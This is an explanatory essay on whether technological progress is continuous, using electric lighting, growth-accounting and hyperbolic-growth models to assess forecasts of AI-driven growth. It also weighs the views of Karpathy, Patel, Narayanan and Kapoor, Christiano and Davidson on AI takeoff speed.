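# Whether technological progress is continuous, and what that means for forecasts of transformative change

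## What it means for progress to be continuous

Technological progress is continuous when tools and methods improve without abrupt departures from their past trend, which may be slow, fast or accelerating. A discontinuity is an abrupt advance far ahead of that trend. Economists, historians of technology and people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which pattern is normal. The disagreement matters for forecasting because past data are of some use in predicting what is coming and when if AI improves along a measurable trend, but are a much poorer guide if it improves in jumps.

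Part of the disagreement is about what "progress" means. It can refer to how well a device works, how many people use it, or how much the economy produces, and any one of these can change smoothly while another changes abruptly.

### Three levels of progress in electric light

Engineers rate a lamp by how much visible light it gives, in lumens, for each watt of power it uses. An old 100-watt bulb gives about 1,600 lumens. Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, which draws on estimates by the economist William Nordhaus, puts an early town-gas lamp at about 0.25 lumens per watt and the electric filament bulb of 1883 at 2.6. This tenfold step makes the arrival of electric light look abrupt. Progress was much smoother within a single technology, and the larger leaps came when people switched from one source of light to another. British gas lighting, for example, improved from 68 lumen-hours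 per kilowatt-hour in 1800 to 880 in 1950, according to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, which works out to a gain of about 1.7 percent a year.

Even at this technical level, the size of the step depends on the measure. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* reports that electricity at first cost five times as much as gas, but electric lighting was ten times as efficient. Leaving aside the cost of lamps and wiring, the tenfold gain in efficiency therefore only roughly halved the price of light, and price matters more than efficiency to a household deciding whether to switch.

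The diffusion of electric lighting, its spread through firms and households after it first worked, took decades. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station, the first commercial central power station in the United States, opened in New York in September 1882. After a month it had 59 customers, who lit about 400 lamps, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. In 1940, when the census first asked about lighting, 78.7 percent of occupied American homes had electric lights. The number of electricians, a rough guide to the years between, rose from about 15,000 in 1890 to 50,717 in 1900, 120,241 in 1910 and 212,964 in 1920. This growth was fast, but its percentage rate fell each decade, and the counts show no sudden conversion. Even the White House, which had electricity from 1891, kept some gas lights until 1902. In Britain most towns had an electricity supplier by the mid-1890s,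 yet few houses used electric light at first, and Visualizing Energy places the rapid shift away from gas around the 1930s. By then electricity had become much cheaper and lamps much better, so gradual improvement in the technology may well have produced a fairly quick change in its use.

Income per person in the US has grown at a nearly constant rate over the long run. It has risen by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a study of world economic history for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The growth economist Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts the rate at roughly 2 percent over the past 150 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, another Open Philanthropy study, names the Great Depression as the only real exception.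 Electrification took place entirely within this period, yet the long-run trend shows no corresponding jump. Growth might have faded without electricity, though, so the lack of a jump doesn't show that electricity did little for the economy.

Modest annual rates of change can add up to very large changes over two centuries. Fouquet and Pearson (2006) calculate in *Seven centuries of energy services* that in Britain, between 1800 and 2000, income per person rose 15-fold, the price of light fell to less than one three-thousandth of its starting value, and the average person's use of light rose 6,500-fold. These changes average about 1.4 percent a year for income, 4 percent for the fall in price and 4.5 percent for use.

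The gap between technical and economic progress is wider in computing. Jones observes that a desktop computer now gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A forecaster who assumes the economy will grow as fast as a technical measure will be badly wrong.

### Productivity, living standards and transformative change

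Economists describe the third level with several quantities that are easy to confuse. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. It rises when people find better methods, but it also rises when workers simply have more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. The usual calculation is

growth of TFP = growth of output − α × growth of capital − (1 − α) × growth of labour,

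where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose that output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, and that α is one third. Labour productivity then grows by about 2 percent. TFP grows by 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3 percent, and the remaining 0.7 points of productivity growth come from the extra capital behind each hour of work. TFP is the closest of the standard measures to "technology", but it is a remainder, so it also absorbs every error in the other terms.

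Living standards are what people can consume and how well they live, and income per person measures them imperfectly. Light is again the classic example. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, Nordhaus (1994) estimated what people had paid for light itself and compared the result with a traditional price index. He found that the traditional index had overstated the growth of the price by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century. Overstating a rise in prices understates the rise in real output by the same factor. Lighting is only one product, and the error for the whole economy could be far smaller.

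Small differences in annual growth rates compound into large differences in output. At 2 percent a year, income doubles in 35 years. At 20 percent it doubles in under four years, and at 30 percent in about two years and eight months. Ten years at 30 percent multiplies output almost 14 times, which would take more than 130 years at 2 percent.

AI forecasters use "transformative change" to mean a change in society and output comparable to the Industrial Revolution. That is hard to test, so many of them use a growth rate instead. Davidson defines "explosive growth" as growth of world output by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate. He reports that his colleague Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to 20 to 30 percent a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) requires world output in a year to exceed 130 percent of its highest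 level in any earlier year. Under this definition, if a catastrophe cut output from 100 to 50 and a recovery took it to 70, the 40 percent growth would not count as explosive.

These thresholds are much more demanding than the comparison with the Industrial Revolution suggests. British income per person rose about 15-fold over the two centuries in which the country industrialised and grew rich, an average of 1.4 percent a year. At 5 percent a year, the same rise would take about 56 years. Most people would surely call that transformative, yet growth would never come near 30 percent. A forecast of no "explosive growth" is therefore compatible with very large changes.

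### One equation for the shapes of progress

A single equation covers most of the paths that people have in mind when they speak of steady or accelerating progress:

dA/dt = k·A^p

Here A is the level of whatever is improving, such as the efficiency of lamps or the output of the world, t is time in years, and k sets the overall speed. The left-hand side is the amount by which A rises per year, and the exponent p determines how much that rise depends on the level already reached. If p = 0, A gains the same amount every year, and progress is linear. If p = 1, the yearly gain is proportional to A, so A grows at a constant percentage rate, which is called exponential or steady growth. If p is above 1, the percentage rate rises with A, and growth is hyperbolic. The percentage rate at any moment is k·A^(p−1), so it falls over time for any p below 1.

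The equation has a history. Roodman traces the version with p above 1 to a 1960 article by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted it to 2,000 years of world population. For such a p the solution, starting from a level A₀, is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) − (p−1)·k·t]^(−1/(p−1)).

The bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = A₀^(1−p) / ((p−1)·k), when A becomes infinite. Von Foerster and his colleagues used this kind of curve to predict an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, evidently as a joke, as *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) notes. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. No real quantity becomes infinite, so growth can follow a hyperbolic curve only for a limited period and must depart from it before the final date.

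If A = 1 at the start and k = 0.02, all the curves start out growing at 2 percent a year. The hyperbolic curve uses p = 1.5, close to the 1.55 that Roodman estimates from world output since 10,000 BCE, which gives A = 1/(1 − 0.01t)².

| Shape | Level after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Growth rate in year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 0) | 1.40 | 2 | 3 | 1% a year |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 1.49 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2% a year |
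| Hyperbolic (p = 1.5) | 1.56 | 4 | infinity | 4% a year |

All of these curves are continuous, the hyperbolic one up to its final date. In year 90 the hyperbolic level is 100 and growth has reached 20 percent a year. By year 99 the level is 10,000. People living through those nine years would see more change than in the previous ninety, even though the curve follows the same rule throughout. A person can therefore expect both continuous progress and an upheaval that would seem very sudden to anyone living through it.

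The table also shows that exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart in a short record. After 20 years their levels differ by 5 percent, and an error of that size in the last measurement would be enough to confuse them. After 50 years they differ by almost half. Longer records separate the curves better, but only if k and p have stayed the same throughout, which is open to dispute. This is one reason careful people disagree about the shape of economic history. US income per person over the past 150 years looks exponential, while world output over 10,000 years looks hyperbolic.

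### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years early the advance came. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted. Suppose that a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new device raises it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the advance came 95 years early. The group calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

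AI Impacts (2019) calculates the past rate as the average rate of progress between the first and last points of the stretch of data that a researcher judges to form one trend. The calculation subtracts the time elapsed, so a century of stagnation followed by a sudden century's worth of progress does not count as a discontinuity. The result also depends heavily on how slow the old trend was. If the measure in the example had been rising by 20 units a year, the same leap to 800 would have been only five years early, too little to count.

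A more serious difficulty is that the size of a discontinuity depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The SS Great Eastern, a very large nineteenth-century civilian ship, was around 400 years ahead of its time if the earlier growth of large ships is extended exponentially. On a hyperbolic trend through the same data, it was 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on whether size is measured by tonnage or displacement. The worked example above has the same problem. An observer in year 90 of the hyperbolic curve who assumed that the 100-fold rise so far was exponential would expect the next 100-fold rise to take another 90 years. It takes nine. By AI Impacts' arithmetic, that is a discontinuity of 81 years, even though the curve has no breaks.

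AI Impacts tries to guard against some of this by asking a researcher to judge whether each advance clearly departed from an established trend, and it calls those that did "robust". This label is subjective, but it is more informative than the number of years alone. About a third of the trends the group examined contained a large, robust discontinuity, but the group had picked those trends because they looked likely to contain one.

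A jump in the level of A is also different from a change in how fast A grows. If k doubled overnight, A would continue from the same level but rise faster. This would appear as a bend in a graph of yearly measurements, but it might well look like a jump if A were measured only once a century.

### Four views of progress

People who expect steady growth take the 2 percent rate of the past 150 years as the best guide to the coming decades. They expect p to stay near 1 and new technologies, including AI, to sustain that rate. Those who expect smooth but accelerating change give more weight to the longer record, and think p is above 1 or will be again once machines can do the inventing. Others think progress comes in jumps, so no smooth curve is a safe guide, because a single breakthrough can put a technology, and perhaps the economy, decades ahead of its trend. Still others think progress has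 already slowed, and that recent inventions have done less for productivity and living standards than electric light and other inventions of its time did.

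## The view that growth will stay on its steady path

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, expects AI to leave the growth rate roughly where it is. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said he had expected AI to show up in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, but couldn't find it. He then looked for computers and mobile phones, which he considered transformative, and couldn't find them either. He concluded that new technologies arrive unfinished and spread slowly. The first iPhone, for example, had no App Store. The gains arrive over so many years that everything is "averaged up into the same exponential", and he expects the same of AI.

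Patel asked Karpathy whether he meant that AI would keep growth at 2 percent, as the internet had, and he agreed. Karpathy isn't claiming that AI will be unimportant, since it would be the next in a line of inventions that sustain that rate.

Much of Karpathy's caution comes from self-driving cars, which he worked on at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. A truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself in 1986, and an early Waymo car gave him a faultless ride around 2014, but he still thinks the job is far from done. In his experience, getting from 90 percent reliability to 99 percent takes as much work as getting from 99 to 99.9. He sees AI research in a similar way, with data, chips and training methods all improving and none of them dominating, which he sums up as "Everything plus 20%".

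### How jumps can average out

Karpathy gives no numbers for the averaging, but a simple model shows how it could work. Suppose an economy depends on 100 equally important technologies. Each has a 10 percent chance of doubling in any year and otherwise stays as it is. Measured as the change in the natural logarithm, a doubling is growth of 69.3 percent. A single technology therefore grows by an average of 0.1 × 69.3, or 6.9 percent, a year. The standard deviation, which measures how much individual years vary around that average, is 69.3 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or about 21 percentage points.

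If the 100 technologies are independent, averaging them leaves the mean at 6.9 percent and divides the standard deviation by √100, to 2.1 points. In about three years out of four, between 7 and 13 technologies double, and the economy grows by 4.9 to 9.0 percent. The economy therefore grows fairly smoothly even though each technology improves in jumps.

For the same model to produce 2 percent growth, each technology must double about once every 35 years. The standard deviation of the growth rate is then 1.2 percentage points for a single year and under 0.4 points for a ten-year average. Anyone who looked for a single invention in that growth rate would fail to find it, as Karpathy did, even if every invention mattered.

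This result depends on technologies improving independently, but they often improve together because they share materials, energy sources or skilled people. A correlation of just 0.1 between every pair raises the standard deviation from 2.1 points to 6.9. Adding more technologies barely reduces it, since at that correlation it can't fall below 6.6.

A technology that speeds up progress in all the others is a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose AI is one of the 100 technologies. If it doubled every year instead of once in ten years, it would add only 0.6 percentage points to growth. But if it raised the yearly chance of doubling for each of the other 99 from 10 to 20 percent, it would add 6.9 points.

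| Assumption | Mean growth per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One technology | 6.9% | 20.8 points |
| 100 independent technologies | 6.9% | 2.1 points |
| 100 technologies, correlation of 0.1 | 6.9% | 6.9 points |
| 100 technologies, one of which doubles the others' chances | 13.8% | 2.8 points |

Equal weights are also a stronger assumption than they look. Karpathy calls GDP an "exponential weighted sum", but in a plain sum of exponentials the fastest-growing part eventually dominates the total. If 1 percent of output grew by 40 percent a year and the rest by 2 percent, total growth would pass 9 percent within ten years. Computing didn't come to dominate the economy this way, because its prices fell as its power rose and its share of spending stayed limited. The model builds in that limit by fixing the weights.

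Averaging supports the claim that growth will be smooth, but not that its rate will be constant. If the chance of doubling rose gradually from 10 to 20 percent over a century, the total would accelerate just as smoothly. The forecast of 2 percent therefore rests mainly on the historical record and on the belief that AI won't change the chance of doubling for everything else.

### AI as normal technology

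Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor also expect gradual change, but for a different reason. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they divide the process by which a single technology reaches the economy into inventing methods, developing applications, and adoption, which becomes diffusion as it spreads through society. Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title give an example of each stage. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a method, and an AI code editor is an application. Early adopters are individuals who use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, people and organisations adapt, which might bring software tailored to each user.

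Each stage is limited by different things. Methods depend on computing power, money and new ideas, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI researchers crowd into popular approaches, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Applications depend on real-world experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, but this took more than two decades because the cars couldn't safely learn from unlimited crashes. Much of firms' knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry or even each company.

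Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

Adoption has its own limit because people must change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These products had been on sale for roughly two years, so the top of that range is about 0.4 points a year. That would add noticeably to 2 percent growth if other sources of growth held steady, but the bottom of the range would be too small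 to notice. Past general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity noticeably, partly because firms had to reorganise around them.

The essay's argument is meant to hold however fast AI methods improve, but it doesn't imply that growth will stay at 2 percent. In a 2026 interview, Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compares AI with electricity and the industrial revolutions and expects the change to take decades. Electricity spread without any visible jump in American growth, but growth sped up during the Industrial Revolution. "Normal technology" is thus a good argument against a sudden boom but a weaker one against a gradual rise in the growth rate.

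Narayanan and Kapoor replied to their critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Some readers had warmed to their original essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was a mistake, because their forecast never depended on AI progress stalling. They also rejected the common claim that AI is spreading at record speed. A company can deploy a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on people using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that instant deployment had probably made diffusion slightly faster.

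Programming has since become the best test of their view, because AI has gone further there than in other work. Karpathy told Patel that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, "just don't work". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he went from writing about 80 percent of his code by hand in November 2025 to leaving about 80 percent to agents in December. By March 2026 he hadn't written a line of code in months, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026). So at least one expert changed the habits of two decades within weeks, much faster than a theory of slow adoption would suggest.

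It is less clear that output has followed. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but ship software only moderately faster, with uncertain benefits for users. Karpathy himself said the main effect was to let him take on more projects, not to work faster. If most of those projects weren't worth doing before, their economic value may be small.

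### Whether AI is just more automation

Patel thinks a true artificial general intelligence (AGI) would differ from earlier technologies because it would be labour itself. Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. Patel imagines billions of such workers inventing things and starting companies. He argues that nobody would need to plan how to fit them into the economy, just as skilled immigrants join it without such a plan.

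In the growth-accounting formula, with capital's share of income at one third, a 20 percent yearly increase in labour adds about 13 percentage points to growth before anyone invests in more capital. This assumes that AI workers can fully replace human ones. In the averaging model, by comparison, a technology with a weight of 1 percent adds only 0.7 points even if it doubles every year.

Karpathy answered that computing was labour too. Computers took over information processing that people used to be paid for, many jobs disappeared, and growth continued as before. He said self-driving cars are now doing the same to driving. This is a fair precedent for machines that replace particular kinds of work. People who lost those jobs could move to tasks that machines couldn't do, and total output still depended on those tasks. Patel's AGI could do those tasks as well, so the precedent doesn't apply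 to it.

Karpathy doesn't believe anything like Patel's AGI will arrive all at once. He expects AI to manage some tasks and fail at others. In call centres, for instance, he imagines AI handling 80 percent of the work and passing the rest to people, who would each supervise several AIs. So the two men are partly forecasting the effects of different kinds of AI.

Patel also pointed out that Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more than 10 percent a year for decades, which shows that people and institutions can cope with such growth. But both cities were catching up, and could import methods that richer economies had already developed. An economy at the frontier would also need AI to produce the new methods.

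### An accelerating past and a constant future

Earlier in the conversation, Patel had asked whether AI was continuous with a "hyper-exponential" trend, in which the percentage growth rate rises over time. Karpathy said yes. Patel then said that growth had been close to zero for most of history and had climbed to 2 percent, and asked whether AI would push it to 20 percent or more. Karpathy replied that the rate had been roughly constant. Patel agreed, but only for the last 200 or 300 years.

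Taken literally, Karpathy's answers conflict. In the equation dA/dt = k·A^p, his "yes" implies that p is above 1, while his constant growth rate implies that p is 1. But an economy could move from the first to the second, and the record suggests the American economy may have done so. At 2 percent a year, income per person rises almost 20-fold in 150 years. If p had been 1.5 throughout, the growth rate would have more than quadrupled over such a rise, and it didn't. So Karpathy can accept that growth accelerated in the past and still predict a constant rate, as long as whatever drove the acceleration has stopped and AI doesn't restart it.

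Patel suggested that what stopped was the rapid growth of population, which levelled off in the leading economies. On his account, more people have more ideas, so AI workers would have the effect of a new population boom. Karpathy offered no rival explanation. He was suspicious of the records from before the Industrial Revolution, but said he had no strong opinion about them. If the records are bad enough, the acceleration itself is in doubt, though this would also undercut Karpathy's own "yes".

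Karpathy also objected that Patel was assuming a discrete jump with no precedent. Patel denied this, saying that someone looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would have found no single decisive invention, yet the economy had moved to growth about ten times as fast. His reply seems right, since a growth rate can rise tenfold without any abrupt step, so evidence against jumps isn't evidence against such a rise. Karpathy had said he was "pretty willing to be convinced", but the exchange ended without agreement. His last comment on the subject was that he understood Patel's view but didn't feel it intuitively.

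In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Karpathy expects both an intelligence explosion and 2 percent growth, as if that growth rate were a law of nature. He thinks Karpathy partly denies the premise of AGI and partly accepts it without following through on its implications. Mowshowitz adds that a design for cheap, unlimited fusion power would break the growth trend by itself, so anyone who expects both superhuman inventors and steady growth must think those inventors will find nothing with an effect that large.

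The charge about the premise is fair, because Patel asked about a full replacement for a human worker and Karpathy answered about something that "is going to fail at some other things". His answer is still legitimate as a forecast of what companies will build. The charge of contradiction is weaker, because AI could improve explosively by technical measures while output grew at 2 percent, just as computing power has grown far faster than productivity. But Karpathy would still need to explain why output growth wouldn't speed up once machines do the inventing, and he doesn't.

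Mowshowitz also disputes the evidence from self-driving cars. Waymo's robotaxis provided 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025, out of perhaps 100 million taxi and app-based rides a week in the United States. At 0.25 percent of the market, they could not have shown up in GDP, whatever effect they have later. AI may likewise be used too little today to show up in the statistics. Computers and mobile phones are better evidence for Karpathy, because they have had decades to affect GDP.

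### Whether AI feeds the other technologies

The steady view's weakest assumption is that no technology speeds up all the rest. AI already seems to speed up its own development. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that benchmark scores at the AI company Anthropic rose as much in one year as they would earlier have risen in two. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure properly.

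Even if the estimate is right, it describes only one technology speeding up its own development. In the averaging model, that adds a fraction of a percentage point to growth unless the benefit spreads to fields such as medicine, energy and construction. The feedback loop may also be too weak to produce runaway progress. The futurist Ramez Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

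In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, was not a crux for them. They argued that the obstacles to using AI lie outside the technology, and that better technical design can't remove them. In a footnote, they conceded that their thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement was achieved. Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, includes this condition in the main text. He defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He still denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

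He reasons that people can hand AI any task they understand well enough to specify, which leaves them the work between the tasks, which is hard to define but essential. Narayanan applied this in September 2026 to a chart of how far Anthropic had automated its own research. The chart's highest level, which he took to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, was at zero. He expects no sudden change even if it reaches 100 percent, because people would still be the bottleneck. A closed loop with no people in it would be different. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) likewise counts AI that materially improves its own training without human oversight as a sign that the usual pattern of technological change has broken.

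## The view that change will be smooth but ever faster

Narayanan treats self-improving AI as a possible break in the normal pattern of technology. People who expect smooth acceleration think the same process will build up gradually, as AI takes over more of the research. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a popular version of this view in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He described technological progress as one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He thought the takeoff had already started, meaning AI's move from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. He imagined a decade's worth of research fitting into a year or even a month. Altman's company sells AI, and his essay contains no model to back the forecast. Others had already worked out the reasoning in more detail.

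### Christiano's argument and his test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual change in his 2018 post *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build. If many people are trying to build the thing, and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will make the worse version first. So before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, people will have a very powerful one, and they will already be using it to earn money, do research and build better AI. Christiano therefore expects the world to have changed radically before the most capable systems arrive.

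This reasoning requires competition, and it requires usefulness to fall gradually as quality falls. It fails for something like a bridge, which is useless if it reaches only 90 percent of the way across a river. Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to his pattern, but he thinks AI will follow the pattern because companies work directly on making AI useful and are unlikely to miss a large, easy improvement. His main opponent, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued when they debated the post in 2021 that a precursor with 95 percent of a technology often has less than 10 percent of its impact.

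Christiano also proposed a test for whether a takeoff is slow, which is that world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year means growth of 100 percent. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is a little under 3 percent a year. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling, at 9 percent a year, before a two-year doubling, at 41 percent. In a fast takeoff, growth would jump from 3 percent a year to something like 3,000 percent without a period of growth around 30 percent in between.

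Christiano's test measures how much warning the economy gives, which is not quite the same as whether progress is continuous. On the hyperbolic curve with p = 1.5, each doubling takes 29 percent of the time left before the curve's final date. The four-year doubling ends 9.7 years before that date and the first one-year doubling begins 3.4 years before it, so more than six years separate them. If p = 2, the gap is only two years. If p is above 3, the one-year doubling begins before the four-year one has finished, so on a strict reading the curve fails the test even though it has no break.

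Past growth has nearly always passed a similar test. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found one possible case, around 9000 BCE, when agriculture began, but records from that time are sparse. Despite this pattern, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

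### How better technology could speed up research

Some people expect a jump when AI becomes able to improve itself. Christiano replies that AI that is "mediocre at self-improvement" will come before AI that is great at it, so AI will speed up research slightly, then significantly, then radically. Growth economists use an equation that shows when this kind of feedback leads to runaway growth:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^φ

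Here A is the level of technology, t is time and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The constant δ sets how productive research is overall. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers add. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of new ideas. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the next discovery. It is positive if better tools and knowledge make research easier, and negative if each advance leaves harder problems to solve. Economists can measure A and R only roughly and must infer λ and φ from how A responded to R in the past, so both exponents are very uncertain.

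Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ·R^λ·A^(φ−1). As long as φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. Steady growth requires R to rise too, and the two rates are then linked:

growth of A = λ × growth of R / (1 − φ)

If λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, for example, technology grows twice as fast as the number of researchers, so progress of 2 percent a year requires 1 percent more researchers every year. It is hard to increase the number of human researchers faster than that for long, because better technology doesn't automatically produce more people.

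It could produce more AI researchers, though. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers people can run on the same chips. Then R = c·A, where c is a constant, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ·c^λ·A^(λ+φ).

This is the earlier equation for the shapes of progress, dA/dt = k·A^p, with p = λ + φ. The table shows three cases, all with λ = 1.

| φ | Growth in researchers that sustains 2% progress | λ + φ | Progress once AI does the research |
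|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% a year | 1.5 | Hyperbolic |
| 0 | 2% a year | 1 | Steady percentage growth |
| −1 | 4% a year | 0 | Linear, so percentage growth fades |

When φ is below 1, the condition for acceleration, λ + φ > 1, is the same as λ/(1 − φ) > 1. This means the loop accelerates only if technology was growing faster than research effort when people did the research. Whether it accelerates is therefore partly an empirical question, though the answer can differ between fields and may change as a field matures.

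The loop is much stronger if AI and robots can also do physical work. People could invest part of each year's output in building more machines, including more AI researchers. Let K be the number of machines, A·K total output and s the share of output that goes into new machines. K then grows at a rate of s·A, so it rises exponentially even if technology does not improve, and faster if it does. If we ignore wear and shortages of land or materials, growth accelerates for any φ below 1, even −1, as long as λ is positive. Much of the difference between models' results comes from whether they include this investment or hold the number of chips fixed.

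### Davidson's models of growth and takeoff

Davidson uses the larger loop in his 2021 study of explosive growth. His explanation of past growth resembles Patel's but includes capital as well as people. A rise in output used to lead to more labour, more capital and better technology, each of which raised output again. The loop weakened with the demographic transition, when people in richer societies began having fewer children. AI workers would restore the link from output to labour, since firms could use the proceeds of growth to make more of them.

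*Explosive growth from AI automation* makes a similar case based on increasing returns to scale, which means that doubling all inputs more than doubles output. A firm that copies its factory and workforce can expect to make twice as much, but a society that doubles its number of researchers also gets more new ideas, which everyone can use at the same time. Electricity and computers did not make the supply of workers and inventors grow along with output.

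The 2021 study leaves open how quickly AI would reach the point of replacing people. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) models that transition. Davidson measures takeoff from the time AI can readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the time it can do all of them. "Readily" means using AI for the task would be profitable and take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation.

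The length of takeoff in this model depends on how much more "effective compute" AI developers need to train the second system than the first, and on how fast they can increase it. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that the second system needs 10,000 times as much. He expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year, and possibly 100-fold. A 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years at fivefold annual growth and two years at 100-fold.

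These rates are high because several kinds of growth multiply together. Studies of image recognition found that algorithms doubled in efficiency every 10 to 16 months, and computing power per dollar had been doubling about every two and a half years. Davidson also expects spending to rise sharply. He values AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks at roughly $10 trillion a year, compared with about $120 billion then going into research on chips and AI software. AI would also do a growing share of that research, probably more than its share of work in the rest of the economy, because AI researchers have plenty of code to train it on and face few barriers to using AI.

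Davidson's median takeoff lasts about three years. He gives a 25 percent chance that it takes less than one year and a 20 percent chance that it takes more than ten. The range is wide largely because nobody has measured the size of the gap. In his aggressive case, the gap is tenfold and effective compute rises 100-fold a year, so takeoff lasts six months. In his conservative case, the gap is 100 million-fold and effective compute roughly triples each year, so takeoff lasts 16 years. A wide gap is plausible because AI's abilities are uneven. AI may handle the 20 percent of tasks that offer abundant data or easy checking long before it can do the rest.

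These figures describe what AI could do, and its actual use would probably lag behind. Davidson tentatively expected people to take about ten years to go from using AI for 20 percent of tasks to using it for more than 95 percent, provided that AI does what they want. This puts him closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on diffusion than his three-year takeoff suggests. He also warned that further arguments could easily change his probabilities.

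### Whether software can improve fast enough on its own

Forethought, a research organisation that Davidson later joined, has focused since 2025 on feedback through software alone. A new chip factory takes years to build, whereas developers can try a better training method on the chips they already have. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson asked how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. This number corresponds to λ/(1 − φ) in the research equation, so progress accelerates if it is above 1. They concluded that it could well be above 1, although the data are thin.

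An accelerating loop can still run out of improvements to find. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that once AI fully automated AI research, there would be about a 60 percent chance of software alone compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into less than one at about 20 percent. Progress at three times the recent rate would be dramatic, but far short of the instant superintelligence that the word "explosion" may suggest.

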